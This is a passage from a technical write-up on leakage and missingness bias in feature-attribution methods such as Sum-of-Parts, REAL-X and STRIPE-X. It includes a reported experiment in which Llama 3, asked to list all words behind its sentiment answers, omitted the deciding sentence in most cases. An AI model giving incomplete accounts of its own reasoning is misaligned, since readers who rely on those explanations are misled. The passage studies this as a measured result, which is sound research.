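If we also know that the mask kept $a$, then $c$ must be 1, and this leak raises the probability from 0.7 to 0.9.

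Now suppose we know which bit the mask kept but not its value. A mask that keeps $a$ means that $c = 1$ and that the label follows $a$, but $a$ could be either value:

$$P(y=1 \mid \text{mask keeps } a) = \tfrac12 \times 0.9 + \tfrac12 \times 0.1 = 0.5$$

| Information | Probability that $y = 1$ |
|---|---|
| $a = 1$ | 0.7 |
| $a = 1$, and the mask keeps $a$ | 0.9 |
| $a = 1$, and the mask keeps $b$ | 0.5 |
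| the mask keeps $a$ | 0.5 |

So no classifier trained on the masks alone could do better than chance at predicting the label. The mask still leaks information, because a classifier that also sees the selected value can use the mask to tell how far to trust that value.

### Predicting labels from masks alone

You et al. tested Sum-of-Parts for leakage with a *probe*, a classifier that receives the masks without the photograph and has to predict the label. On ImageNet-S, a convolutional probe was right 0.10% of the time, which is chance for 1,000 classes. Masks from two gradient methods leaked much more, with probe accuracies of 13.40% and 10.66%. You et al. conclude that the groups in Sum-of-Parts do not leak information about the label compared with those of other models.

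A linear probe, which only learns a number for each position in the mask and adds these up, reached 2.62%. That is low but 26 times chance, so the masks do contain some information about the label, which the convolutional probe must have missed. A convolutional network applies the same small windows everywhere, which suits it to shapes more than to exact positions. The probe may also have trained badly, so its 0.10% could be due to the probe as much as to the masks.

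A better probe wouldn't settle whether the mask leaks, because in the three-bit example the mask leaks even though every probe scores at chance. Leakage by control flow is also the form one would most expect from Sum-of-Parts, since it doesn't require the generator and predictor to share a code.

The test can also suggest leakage where there is none. Suppose the label equals one bit $s$, and the mask always keeps $s$, along with a second feature $t$ if $s = 1$ and a third feature $u$ if $s = 0$. A probe could predict the label perfectly by checking whether the mask contains $t$ or $u$. But anyone who sees the kept values already knows $s$, so the mask adds nothing and there is no leakage. Similarly, a mask that fits a giraffe in a photograph is tall and narrow, and a probe could learn this, but the giraffe is visible in the kept patches. Even the linear probe's 2.62% might therefore be harmless.

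What the engineer needs to know is whether the mask helps somebody who already has the kept patches.

### Scoring an explanation by its values

The separate classifier in the MNIST experiment comes close to this. Jethani and colleagues call the method EVAL-X. In the version that Puli and colleagues analyse, the score is the average log-probability of the right label given only the kept values:

$$\text{EVAL-X}(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y \mid x_v)\big], \qquad v = g(x)$$

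The probability inside the logarithm does not condition on the generator having chosen $v$, so encoding the answer in the positions of the selected features does not raise the score. Scores are negative, and higher is better. Puli and colleagues prove that masks with the best possible score never leak. The values these masks select must predict the answer as well as the whole input does, so the choice of mask adds no further information about it.

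But a mask may not be able to reach the best possible score if it has to be small. In the three-bit example, the best score is −0.33, and it takes two bits: $c$ together with the bit that it points to. If only one bit is allowed, the leaking mask scores

$$0.9 \ln 0.7 + 0.1 \ln 0.3 \approx -0.44,$$

while a mask that always keeps $a$, and so can't leak, scores −0.61. EVAL-X ranks the leaking mask above the one that doesn't leak.

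Puli and colleagues therefore add a direct measurement of the leak, which they call ENCODE-METER:

$$\phi(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,I(E_v;\, y \mid x_v = a)\,\big]$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, a standard measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent, so $\phi$ is zero exactly when there is no leakage. Subtracting it from EVAL-X with a large weight $\alpha$ gives STRIPE-X:

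$$\text{STRIPE-X}(g) = \text{EVAL-X}(g) - \alpha\,\phi(g)$$

They use $\alpha = 20$ throughout. For the three bits, the formulas give the following.

| Bits that the mask keeps | Leakage | EVAL-X | ENCODE-METER | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ and the bit it points to | no | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| only the bit that $c$ points to | yes | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| always $a$ | no | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
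| always $c$ | no | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

The last row is also a threshold. Someone who knows nothing about the input and gives each of two equally common labels a probability of one half scores $\ln 0.5$, or −0.69. An explanation without leakage can't score lower, since the values of its selected features can only help. So if the estimates are right, a STRIPE-X score below −0.69 means that the explanation leaks.

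A score above the threshold is less informative, because a leaking explanation can still pass. Puli and colleagues prove that a large enough $\alpha$ will push any leaking explanation's score below that of every explanation that doesn't leak, but how large $\alpha$ must be depends on the size of the leak. With $\alpha = 20$, for example, an explanation with an EVAL-X score of −0.40 and an ENCODE-METER of 0.01 would get −0.60 and pass.

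Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs, so two networks estimate them. One predicts the label from random subsets of the input, as before. The other predicts which mask the generator chose, given the kept values, both with and without the label. If the label makes the mask easier to predict, the mask must carry information about the label.

### Cats, dogs and a coloured patch

Puli and colleagues tested the scores on pictures made of four square patches. The two patches on the right each show a cat or a dog. If the upper left patch is blue, the label indicates whether the upper animal is a dog, and if it is red, whether the lower one is. The researchers wrote five rules for choosing a mask and scored each on 10,000 test pictures.

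| Patches that the mask keeps | Leakage | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| the colour and the animal that counts | no | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| always the lower animal | no | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| one of the colour patches, chosen by the label | by position | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| the patch that best suggests the label | by prediction | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| only the animal that counts | by control flow | −0.41 | −0.87 |

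EVAL-X detects the rule that leaks by position but ranks the other two leaking rules above the fixed mask. STRIPE-X scores all three below −0.69. ROAR, an older test that measures how little information the unselected patches contain about the label, gave two of the leaking rules the same top score as the first row.

The control-flow rule came closer to passing than it appears. The drop from −0.41 to −0.87 implies an ENCODE-METER of about 0.023. If the networks could recognise every cat and dog, the true value would be 0.22, so this estimate is probably much too low. With $\alpha = 10$ the rule would have scored about −0.64 and passed. Puli and colleagues report that $\alpha = 20$ separated the explanations known to leak from those known not to, but an engineer working with real photographs has no such known cases to check the setting against.

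They also ran REAL-X on these pictures and allowed it one patch. It kept the relevant animal in every picture and never the colour, following the rule in the last row. In a simulation much like the three-bit example, restricted to one feature, it chose the same kind of mask for at least 80% of inputs. REAL-X had kept the deciding feature every time in the 2021 simulations, but there it could keep as many features as it needed, subject to a penalty. When it can keep only one, the animal is more useful than the colour, so the size limit leads REAL-X to leak.

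Like REAL-X, Sum-of-Parts has a fixed limit on the size of each group and a predictor that doesn't adapt to the generator. REAL-X shows that these two features together don't prevent leakage. They do stop the generator and predictor from agreeing on a code, which was enough to raise accuracy under EVAL-X from 57% to 87% on MNIST. But Puli and colleagues found that several leaking explanations get the best possible score when EVAL-X measures accuracy instead of log-probabilities, so the 87% doesn't show that REAL-X's masks were free of leakage.

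### Words that a language model picks

Leakage can occur whenever a model or method selects parts of an input as an explanation. Puli and colleagues gave the language model Llama 3 invented film reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow." Each ended with either "That is it" or an instruction to swap the adjectives, which in this example would make the movie resplendent. The model had to say whether each review was positive and list the words behind its answer.

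For the review above, it listed only "hollow". With the instruction to reverse, it listed only "resplendent". In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied. On the five most common selections, the EVAL-X score was −0.497 and the ENCODE-METER was 0.114, so STRIPE-X was $-0.497 - 20 \times 0.114 \approx -2.78$, far below −0.69.

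Puli and colleagues present the result as leakage despite an instruction in the prompt to include every word the model had looked at. But the prompt also included an instruction to use as few words as possible. The model may have followed the second instruction at the expense of the first, much as REAL-X did when it could select only one patch. The result still shows that a reader can't rely on such a list to be complete, even when the prompt includes an instruction to make it complete.

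### Explanations that depend on the class

One source of leakage is explaining one class at a time. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call a method *class-dependent* if its scores change with the class being explained, as they do in SHAP, LIME and GradCAM. When such a method explains the true label, it can give low scores to all the features that are evidence against that label. If those features are then dropped, the rest may predict the label better than the whole input does.

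For example, a hospital note says that a patient "denies chest pain". Given the full text, the patient has a 55% chance of being readmitted. An explanation for "readmitted" could drop the word "denies", and the rest of the note would then suggest an 80% chance.

Using the predicted label instead of the true one solves part of the problem. The explanation is then a function of the input alone, and Jethani and colleagues prove that it can't beat the full input on average. It can still make the predicted class look more likely than it is for particular patients. They recommend *distribution-aware* methods, which try to preserve the probabilities of all the classes. For a subset $S$ of the features, the quantity to keep small is

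$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y \mid x)\,\|\,P(y \mid x_S)\big),$$

the same divergence that the fidelity score uses. Leaving out "denies" would move the probability from 55% to 80%, so such a method would tend to keep the word.

The high probe accuracies for the gradient masks fit this account, since a gradient map for one class yields a mask that depends on the class. The engineer therefore has another reason to compare the group weights for both classes in Sum-of-Parts, because groups with high weight for "waterbird" will tend to leave out patches that count as evidence for "landbird".

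However, preserving the probabilities does not prevent leakage by control flow. REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues count among the distribution-aware methods, leaked on the cats and dogs. In the three-bit example, if $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and $c = 1$, the label is 1 with probability 0.9. That probability is 0.7 given only $a$, 0.3 given only $b$, and 0.5 given only $c$. The best single bit to keep is therefore $a$, the one that $c$ points to, so the mask again depends on $c$, which it hides.

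### Training against an attacker

Text classifiers that predict from a few extracted words, as FRESH does, have the same problem. In this approach, called *rationalization*, researchers usually train the generator, which picks the words, together with the predictor. They have long known that the two can come to rely on meaningless words. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) show a beer review labelled positive for appearance, from which the generator picked only a full stop. They say they chose an extreme case.

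The paper's explanation is that the generator creates a spurious correlation that the dataset doesn't contain. For example, full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews. But if the generator picks them slightly more often from positive ones, the predictor sees mostly positive labels next to full stops and learns to use them. The generator then gets rewarded for picking full stops from positive reviews, and the correlation grows. Cleaning the data can't prevent this, because the correlation comes from the generator. Researchers had treated the extracts as samples from $P(Y, Z)$, the natural distribution of labels and extracts, but they come from $P(Y, Z \mid g)$, which depends on the generator $g$.

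As evidence, Liu and colleagues trained a generator to keep about 10% of each text, with no reward for accuracy, so its selections were essentially random. A predictor trained on these selections reached about 95% accuracy on the training texts. When a predictor trained on full texts was given the same selections, its accuracy was about 58%, so the selections seemed to contain little real sentiment.

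The experiment supports less than it seems to. The predictor did not reach 95% on new texts, so it had largely memorised the training set. The one-pixel code on MNIST, by contrast, worked on pictures that the networks had not trained on. A predictor that has received only complete texts may also do badly on fragments for other reasons. The experiment does show that a predictor readily fits meaningless patterns, and the feedback between the two networks can start from such patterns.

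Their remedy adds a third network, an attacker, which picks words from a text to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that full stops mean "positive", the attacker can pick full stops from negative reviews. Training then teaches the predictor to answer 50–50 on whatever the attacker picks:

$$\min_{\text{predictor}} \ H\big(y, h(\text{generator's words})\big) + H\big([\tfrac12, \tfrac12],\, h(\text{attacker's words})\big)$$

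Here $H$ is cross-entropy, the usual classification error, and $h$ is the predictor. The generator no longer gains anything by picking full stops. Liu and colleagues report that their method outperforms recent methods on six text datasets and two graph datasets.

This targets the agreement between generator and predictor, so it should work against leakage by position. It probably helps less with control flow, where the kept words are real evidence and the problem is what the mask leaves out. FRESH avoids the feedback differently, by training its two networks separately. The first network gets no reward for developing a code, but the second trains on the first one's extracts and can still learn any accidental pattern in them.

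### Choosing only from what is already kept

In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) asked what conditions a generator must meet to make leakage impossible. They distinguished *label leakage*, essentially as defined above, from *feature leakage*, where the mask reveals the values of features it leaves out. In their example, the label is the sum of two independent bits.

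| First bit | Second bit | Kept | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | first bit | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | second bit | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | second bit | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

The mask keeps fewer than one bit on average, but anyone who knows the rule can recover both bits and the label in every row. For instance, if the explanation shows only that the second bit is 0, the first must be 1, because the mask would have been empty if the first bit were 0.

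They prove that a generator has neither kind of leakage if and only if the probability of choosing a mask depends only on the values that the mask keeps. If two photographs agree on every patch in mask $v$, the generator must be equally likely to choose $v$ for both:

$$x_v = x'_v \ \Rightarrow\ P\big(g(x) = v\big) = P\big(g(x') = v\big)$$

This is stricter than the condition of Puli and colleagues, who allow irrelevant noise outside the mask to influence the choice. The stricter rule helps with debugging because it closes the second route by which a patch can affect the output, through the choice of mask. If the engineer replaces the forest behind the duck and the forest is not in the mask, the generator is as likely to choose that mask as before, and the predictor receives the same patches. If the generator is deterministic, the output can't change.

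An ordinary generator breaks this rule because it takes the whole photograph as input. Oosterhuis and colleagues propose one that starts with an empty mask and reveals patches step by step, a process they call *sequential unmasking without reversion*. At each step, a network receives only the patches revealed so far. It outputs the probability of stopping and, if it continues, the probability of revealing each remaining patch. Revealed patches stay in the mask, so the network never receives the patches outside the final mask and they can't influence its decisions.

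The first step has to be the same for every photograph, because nothing has been revealed yet. The generator might begin with a patch near the centre, find water, and move up until it reaches the duck. The water stays in the mask, so the engineer can now see that the search went through it, and she can also see the order of the steps. She still can't tell whether the water only helped to find the duck or also counted toward the label.

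The drawback is that the masks are larger or the predictions worse. For the three bits, this generator can reveal $c$ first and then the bit it points to, which gives 90% accuracy with two bits. If it may keep only one bit, its choice can't depend on $c$, and the best it can do is 70% accuracy, either by keeping the same bit every time or by picking one at random. The leaking mask gets 90% with one bit, and the extra 20 points come entirely from $c$, which it doesn't show.

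## Blanked inputs, lost accuracy and which model is explained

A mask that contains no information about the label can still distort the prediction. Sum-of-Parts gives the predictor each group as a mostly black image with 39 visible patches. The predictor was trained to classify complete photographs, and that training did not determine what it should output for such an image. If it labels the group containing the lake "waterbird", the reason may be the water, the black area or the outline of the visible patches.

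The outline of a blanked region can resemble an object. Black squares scattered over a photograph look like a crossword puzzle, which is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A connected hole can have the shape of the object that was removed, and *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* warns that this distorts estimates of what a network relies on. If the engineer cuts out the duck along its exact outline and the network still predicts "waterbird", she may conclude that it relies on the lake when it is responding to the duck-shaped hole.

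### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), a different team from the one behind FRESH, studied errors caused by how a tester removes part of an input rather than by the loss of that part. They call these errors *missingness bias*. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They removed 16-by-16-pixel patches step by step, either in random order or starting with the most or least prominent.

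The removed patches were painted black for ResNet-50, but for ViT-S their tokens were dropped. A vision transformer first turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that includes the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so a tester can delete the tokens of the removed patches without putting a fill in their place.

Blacking out patches shifted ResNet-50's predictions from an even spread over the classes toward a few unrelated ones, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its labels changed quickly even when the least prominent patches were blacked out first. By the time a quarter of the image was blacked out, the new labels were mostly unrelated to the old ones. ViT-S's predictions stayed evenly spread, and when a label did change, the new one was usually related to the old one. For example, a photograph of a flatworm was relabeled as a sea slug.

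This comparison changes both the network and the method of removal, so it can't show which of them matters. In an appendix that separates the two, ViT-S with blackened patches had much less bias than ResNet-50, but more than ViT-S with dropped tokens. The result for blackened patches is the relevant one for Sum-of-Parts, because it gives its transformer zeros in place of removed features.

Missingness bias also makes post-hoc explanations less reliable. Jain, Salman and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours, and the top patches for different colours overlapped hardly more than random choices would. They then blanked the top patches according to four explanations: ResNet-50's own, one from a second ResNet-50 with a different random start, one from the transformer ViT-S, and a random one. ResNet-50's labels changed at about the same rate with all four, so the test couldn't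 be used to distinguish a real explanation from a random one. When they dropped tokens from ViT-S, its labels changed fastest with its own explanation. ViT-S's explanations were also perfectly consistent across colours, but this isn't evidence that they are better, since dropping tokens uses no colour.

### Are transformers safe?

Other studies also found that transformers handle blanked inputs better. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, set random patches to zero. With half of the patches removed, accuracy was 0.1% for ResNet-50 and 70% for DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size. With 80% removed, the same share as in Sum-of-Parts, DeiT transformers reached about 60%. *Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) also found that transformers outperform ResNet-50 when patches are zeroed. *Token-Based Detection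 of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows examples of masked photographs that only the transformers classified correctly when run with tokens dropped.

You and colleagues cite the 2022 study to argue that blanking does little harm to their transformer, and they credit the varied ways developers alter training images. But Jain, Salman and colleagues trained both networks with only random crops and mirror images, so those alterations can't explain the difference they found between the two. *Towards Improved Input Masking* does report, however, that a ResNet-50 lost far less accuracy under masking if its training images had included grey patches. With the layer-by-layer masking described earlier, ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy with half of its input removed, so the 0.1% isn't a fixed limit of convolutional networks.

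In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer to detect tumours in brain scans. It correctly labelled one scan "tumor", but switched to "healthy" when they blanked irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible. Over many scans, masking shifted the predictions toward "healthy", even when the masks avoided the central patches where a tumour was most likely to be.

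The engineer's classifier has two labels and a narrow range of pictures, so it may resemble the brain-scan model more than an ImageNet model. Sridhar and colleagues say nobody yet knows how the bias depends on the variety of the data and the type of network.

A bias toward one label could distort her explanation without violating the guarantee. In the earlier example, the duck's group scored 4.0 with a weight of 0.7 and the lake's scored 2.0 with a weight of 0.3, for an output of 3.4. If the black fill alone adds 1.5 to every group's score, the scores without it would be 2.5 and 0.5, and the output would be 1.9. The lake's share of the output would fall from 18% to 8%. The contributions add up exactly in both cases, so checking their sum can't reveal the bias. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*,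 found that networks give unreliable probabilities for the altered inputs that explanation methods use. A group's score may therefore be too high or too low even when its label is right.

### Other ways to remove a patch

A different fill colour helps only a little. Grey did better than black in *Towards Improved Input Masking*, but Jain, Salman and colleagues found much the same bias in ResNet-50 when they filled the removed patches with the dataset's average colour, a random colour per image or a random colour per pixel. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, but the researchers could still roughly recognise the object in a fully blurred picture, so the invariance proof does not hold for blurring.

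Another option is to have a generative model fill the gaps with natural-looking content. *Towards Improved Input Masking* points out that such a model may restore what the tester removed, such as a dog's snout. Backgrounds pose a greater danger for the engineer. A generative model that receives only the duck will probably add water around it, because ducks are usually on water. The invariance proof still holds, since the added water depends only on the kept patches, but the predictor may then rely on water that isn't in any group.

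Dropping the masked tokens removes the fill, but the remaining tokens keep their position codes. A transformer can therefore still respond to where the visible patches lie, and information can leak through their positions. *Towards Improved Input Masking* goes too far when it says that dropping tokens makes a transformer completely insensitive to the mask's shape.

Sridhar and colleagues leave the network and the inputs alone and correct the outputs instead. If $z$ is the list of logits for a masked input, they replace it with

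$$R(z) = Wz + b,$$

where $W$ is a table of numbers and $b$ a list of them. They fit both so that the corrected output for a masked input matches the label that the same network gave the complete input. Because the bias varies with how much is missing, they recommend a separate correction for each share of removed features.

The bias measure compares how often the network predicts each class on complete and on masked inputs, using the same divergence as the fidelity score. By this measure, the correction often did as well as or better than retraining and dropping tokens. Retraining left a bias of 0.00067 on brain scans, 0.027 on chest X-rays and 0.022 on images of breast tissue. The measure is lenient, because a network that swapped two patients' labels would keep the same class frequencies and get a perfect score of zero. The brain scans provide better evidence, because the patches that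 LIME and SHAP picked there preserved the prediction better after the correction than before.

This correction would fit into Sum-of-Parts without breaking invariance, because $R$ depends only on the predictor's output for a masked group. With 1,000 classes, $R$ has 1,001,000 parameters. Sridhar and colleagues warn that this many may overfit, and suggest using only the diagonal of $W$, which leaves 2,000. However, correcting the logits cannot restore evidence that the mask has removed. If a group shows only sky, fitting $R$ to the original labels can at best capture which label is more common.

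| Method | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Black or grey fill, frozen predictor | the predictor remains the original network | unfamiliar inputs |
| Blur | less bias | removed patches still reach the predictor |
| Generated content | natural-looking pictures | can repaint the object or its usual background |
| Dropped tokens | no fill | only for transformers; positions still visible |
| Corrected logits | cheap, with the network unchanged | can't repair what happens inside the network |
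| Retraining on masked inputs | masked inputs become familiar | the predictor becomes a different network |

### Retraining the predictor

Retraining is the most direct remedy. Jain, Salman and colleagues trained new copies of both networks with a random half of the patches removed. With the retrained ResNet-50, many more patches could be removed before the predicted label changed, and LIME's explanations became distinguishable from random ones. The retrained ViT-S behaved much like the original, so they consider retraining unnecessary for transformers when the tokens for removed patches are dropped. The brain scan results suggest that engineers should first check whether this holds for their own networks.

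A retrained predictor can learn to infer the label from the mask itself if it is trained on the generator's own masks, but not if it is trained on random masks, as in REAL-X. Suppose the generator happens to choose wide groups for waterbirds and tall ones for landbirds. A frozen predictor has had no training signal linking width to waterbirds, but a retrained one will soon learn the link. The original FRESH carries this risk. *Towards Improved Input Masking* also argues that masking during training is not enough to prevent a network from relying on a mask's shape.

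Random masks have a different disadvantage for debugging. Suppose a duck covers 10 of the 196 patches. A random mask that keeps 39 patches hides the whole duck about one time in ten, but the training label is still "waterbird". The predictor can get such examples right only by using the surroundings, so retraining could teach it to rely on water even if the original network didn't.

This is an example of a broader objection to retraining, that findings about the retrained network might not hold for the original. The ROAR paper raised this objection, and Jain, Salman and colleagues repeat it. Sum-of-Parts avoids part of it by freezing its predictor, but the predictor then has to handle unfamiliar inputs.

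### The cost in accuracy

You et al. measured how many more mistakes a network makes when it has to predict from groups of input features. They used one photograph for each of 919 classes in ImageNet-S, and the reading task described earlier.

| Model | Error on ImageNet-S | Error on the reading task |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 9.7% | 31.8% |
| Sum-of-Parts | 26.7% | 36.6% |
| Converted SHAP | 30.6% | 45.5% |
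| Converted LIME | 32.7% | 47.5% |
| BagNet | 50.1% | not tested |
| FRESH variant | 53.7% | 38.6% |

Of the converted models, Sum-of-Parts has the lowest error on photographs. On the reading task, it ties for the lowest error, 36.6%, with a converted version of RISE, a post-hoc method based on random masks. But the error of Sum-of-Parts on photographs is still almost three times that of the original network. In the cosmology study, the average squared error also almost tripled, from 0.009 to 0.025.

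The gaps between the methods are harder to interpret. The FRESH variant has no retrained classifier, so its 53.7% measures how accurately the frozen transformer classifies from one blanked picture, and is weak evidence about the original FRESH design. BagNet isn't a conversion of the same network.

Converted SHAP and LIME use one group each, while Sum-of-Parts can use up to 20. Its error was 6 percentage points higher with 2 groups than with 5. If 5 groups do about as well as 20, its error with 2 groups would be roughly 33%, no better than LIME's with one. So much of Sum-of-Parts' lead may come from using more groups rather than better ones.

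These figures also don't show why the error rises. The groups may leave out evidence that the original network needs, or they may include it but the black fill may spoil the prediction. Running the same groups with the other tokens dropped instead of blacked out would help distinguish these causes. If the error fell sharply, the fill would be the main cause of the increase.

### Two models with different predictions

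An engineer who converts her classifier has two models. The *original model* receives the complete photograph, and the *converted model* predicts from the groups. Additivity and invariance are properties of the converted model and don't necessarily hold for the original.

The error rates show how far apart the two must be. Let $b$ be the share of photographs that only the original gets right, $c$ the share that only the converted model gets right, and $d$ the share that both get wrong. Then

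$$c + d = 9.7\%, \qquad b + d = 26.7\%, \qquad b - c = 17.0\%.$$

Since $c$ can't be negative, $b$ is at least 17.0%, or about 156 of the 919 test photographs. On each of these, one model is right and the other is wrong, so their labels differ, and the explanation accounts for a label that the original model didn't give.

The two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which is at most 9.7% + 26.7% = 36.4% of the photographs, so they disagree on between 17.0% and 36.4% of them. On the reading task, they disagree at least 4.8% of the time. An engineer can measure the disagreement directly by running both models on her own photographs and counting how often they differ.

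### From the converted model back to the original

Suppose the converted model gives the lake's group a waterbird score of 2.0 and a weight of 0.3. Because the predictor is frozen, the score also describes the original network, which outputs 2.0 when it receives the lake on a black background. If the predictor were retrained, the score would describe only the converted model. The weight describes only the converted model in either case, because it comes from the group selector, which the original network doesn't have.

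The score still doesn't show how the original model uses water when the rest of the picture is visible. The model could be the "or" network from earlier, which needs only a waterbird or water. It could also be a network that relies on the bird and uses the water only if it detects no bird.

| Picture | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| duck on a lake | waterbird | waterbird |
| the lake alone, the rest black | waterbird | waterbird |
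| sparrow in front of a lake | waterbird | landbird |

If the engineer converts either network and runs it on the duck photograph, she finds that the lake alone is enough for it to answer "waterbird". This is a fault in the first network but harmless in the second, because the photographs she cares about all contain a bird. Conversion can even introduce a fault in the second network. Given the sparrow photograph, the converted version may put most of its weight on the lake's group and answer "waterbird", although the original gets it right.

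Conversely, the original model may have faults that the converted model lacks. If the original relies on the bluish tint of the whole scene, or on a duck and a distant shoreline together, there may be no group of 39 patches that contains enough of the image to reveal this. Finding no faults in the converted model is therefore not a reason to approve the original.

A fault in the converted model is best treated as a possible fault in the original. To check, the engineer should first keep only the photographs that both models label the same way, because on the others she would be explaining a prediction the original didn't make. In the ImageNet-S case, this removes at least 17% of the photographs, probably the harder ones, so it may also hide a fault that mostly affects hard cases. Matching labels also don't show that both models chose the label for the same reason, as the duck photograph shows.

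Next, she can check for missingness bias by applying the lake's mask to photographs of lawns, and to the lake again with several fill colours. If the frozen predictor also predicts "waterbird" for the lawns, the outline or the fill is responsible, not the water. If the prediction for the lake changes with the fill colour, the finding is too unreliable to act on.

For the last step, which needs no conversion, she gives the original model complete photographs of ducks on lawns and sparrows in front of lakes, and counts its mistakes. She also needs a comparison, such as the same species on their usual backgrounds, because an edited or unusual photograph may cause mistakes for other reasons. If the model labels 4 of 100 sparrows as waterbirds in front of a lake and 3 of 100 in a field, she has little reason to blame the water. If it mislabels 40 of 100 in front of a lake, the fault is in the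 original model, regardless of how the conversion changed it.

She could instead deploy the converted model. Its explanations would then describe the model that makes the decisions, so she wouldn't have to transfer any findings to the original. But on ImageNet-S, the converted model makes 17 more mistakes per 100 photographs and needs about 20 times the computation.

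## Checking whether predictions rest on the object or the background

Each explanation covers one photograph. Before the engineer approves her classifier, she needs to know how often it relies on the background, so she has to combine the explanations of many photographs.

Removing known spurious correlations isn't enough. Szandała and Maciejewski (2021), in *Automated Method for Evaluating Neural Network's Attention Focus*, repeated the wolf and husky experiment with 40 photographs of each animal, making sure that not all the wolves stood in snow. This time the heat maps marked trees and branches, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs.

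### Measuring the object share

The engineer runs the converted model on photographs that come with an outline of the labelled object, and separates the correct predictions from the wrong ones. For each photograph, she takes the groups with nonzero weight for the label that the model predicted. If the model classified a duck as a landbird, she takes the groups for "landbird", because they explain the mistake.

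Next she computes each group's *object share*, the fraction of its area that lies on the object. If $M$ is the set of pixels inside the outline and $G_i$ the set of pixels in group $i$, then

$$o_i = \frac{|G_i \cap M|}{|G_i|}$$

She averages these shares over the groups of one photograph, in proportion to the size of their contributions $\alpha_i$:

$$O = \frac{\sum_i |\alpha_i|\, o_i}{\sum_i |\alpha_i|}$$

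The absolute values prevent a group that counts against the label from cancelling one that counts for it.

The averaging rule matters a lot. In the earlier example, the duck's group had a weight of 0.7 and a contribution of 2.8, and the lake's group had a weight of 0.3 and a contribution of 0.6. Suppose 30 of the 39 patches in the duck's group lie on the duck, and none of the patches in the lake's group do.

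| How the groups count | Object share of the photograph |
|---|---|
| equally | 38% |
| by weight | 54% |
| by contribution | 63% |

Averaging by contribution most closely matches how the model computes its predictions. But contributions depend partly on the overall level of the logits, which training does not determine. She should therefore also average by weight, and distrust a finding that appears under only one rule.

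She also needs a baseline for the object share. If the duck fills 63% of the photograph, groups of randomly chosen patches will have an average object share of 63%. A model could beat this baseline just by favouring the middle of the picture, because objects in large datasets tend to be centred, as Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) point out in *ForAug*. To rule this out, she can lay each photograph's masks over other photographs and measure the object share there. If the model finds the object, the share should be clearly higher when the masks are on their own photographs.

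### The result on ImageNet-S

For Sum-of-Parts, You et al. found that the object share was 64.9% when the model was right and 57.3% when it was wrong. The share was also higher for correct predictions in the other models they tested. They conjecture that using objects rather than spurious correlations with the background helps the model predict correctly.

With an error of 26.7% on 919 photographs, one per class, the model made about 674 correct predictions and 245 wrong ones. They give no margin of error for the two percentages, but we can put a limit on it. Because a share lies between 0 and 1, its standard deviation can't exceed $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ when its mean is $p$. That is 0.477 for the correct predictions and 0.495 for the wrong ones. If each photograph counts once, the standard error of the difference is at most

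$$\sqrt{\frac{0.477^2}{674} + \frac{0.495^2}{245}} \approx 0.037$$

The gap of 7.6 points is about twice this worst case, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

When reporting these percentages, You and colleagues don't say whether they averaged the groups equally or by weight, or whether they used the groups for the predicted label or the true one when a prediction was wrong. One clue is that 64.9% and 57.3% average out to 62.9% over all 919 photographs, almost the same as the model's intersection over union (IOU) of 0.630, another of their results.

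Object share and IOU shouldn't agree so closely when measured on the same groups. IOU divides the same overlap by an area at least as large, so it is lower than object share unless the group covers the whole object. The 0.630 and the two percentages are probably one measurement, reported first for all photographs and then split by correctness, unless the researchers combined the groups differently each time. That measurement is more likely to be object share, because the researchers label the chart's axis as a percentage of object pixels, and an average IOU this high would be surprising for groups of a fixed size.

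Another problem is that, with only one photograph per class, every comparison between right and wrong predictions also compares different classes. The 245 classes the model got wrong may differ from the others in many ways, such as having smaller objects or more cluttered scenes.

A wrong prediction can also come from a second object. Suppose a photograph labelled "duck" also shows a rowing boat, and the model predicts "boat" from groups that cover the boat. If the outline marks only the duck, the boat counts as background, so the object share is close to zero even though the model relied on an object.

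### How object size can produce the gap

Every group in the ImageNet model has 39 patches, however large the object is. If the duck covers only 20 patches, its share of a group can't exceed 20/39, or 51%, even if the predictor uses nothing but the duck. Small objects are also usually harder to classify because they show less detail. These two effects could produce the whole gap even if no backgrounds were misleading.

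In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs, the objects come in two sizes, and a model finds them equally well whether or not it then labels them correctly.

| Object size | Photographs | Object patches per group | Object share | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 patches | 440 | 16 | 41% | 286 | 154 |
| 60 patches | 560 | 31 | 79% | 448 | 112 |

The model is wrong on 35% of the small objects and 20% of the large ones, so small objects make up 39% of its correct predictions and 58% of its wrong ones. The average object share is 64.5% for correct predictions and 57.2% for wrong ones, almost the same as the published figures.

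The invented numbers in the table show that two averages aren't enough to distinguish the conjecture from an effect of size, but they aren't evidence that size explains the real gap.

### Correcting for size

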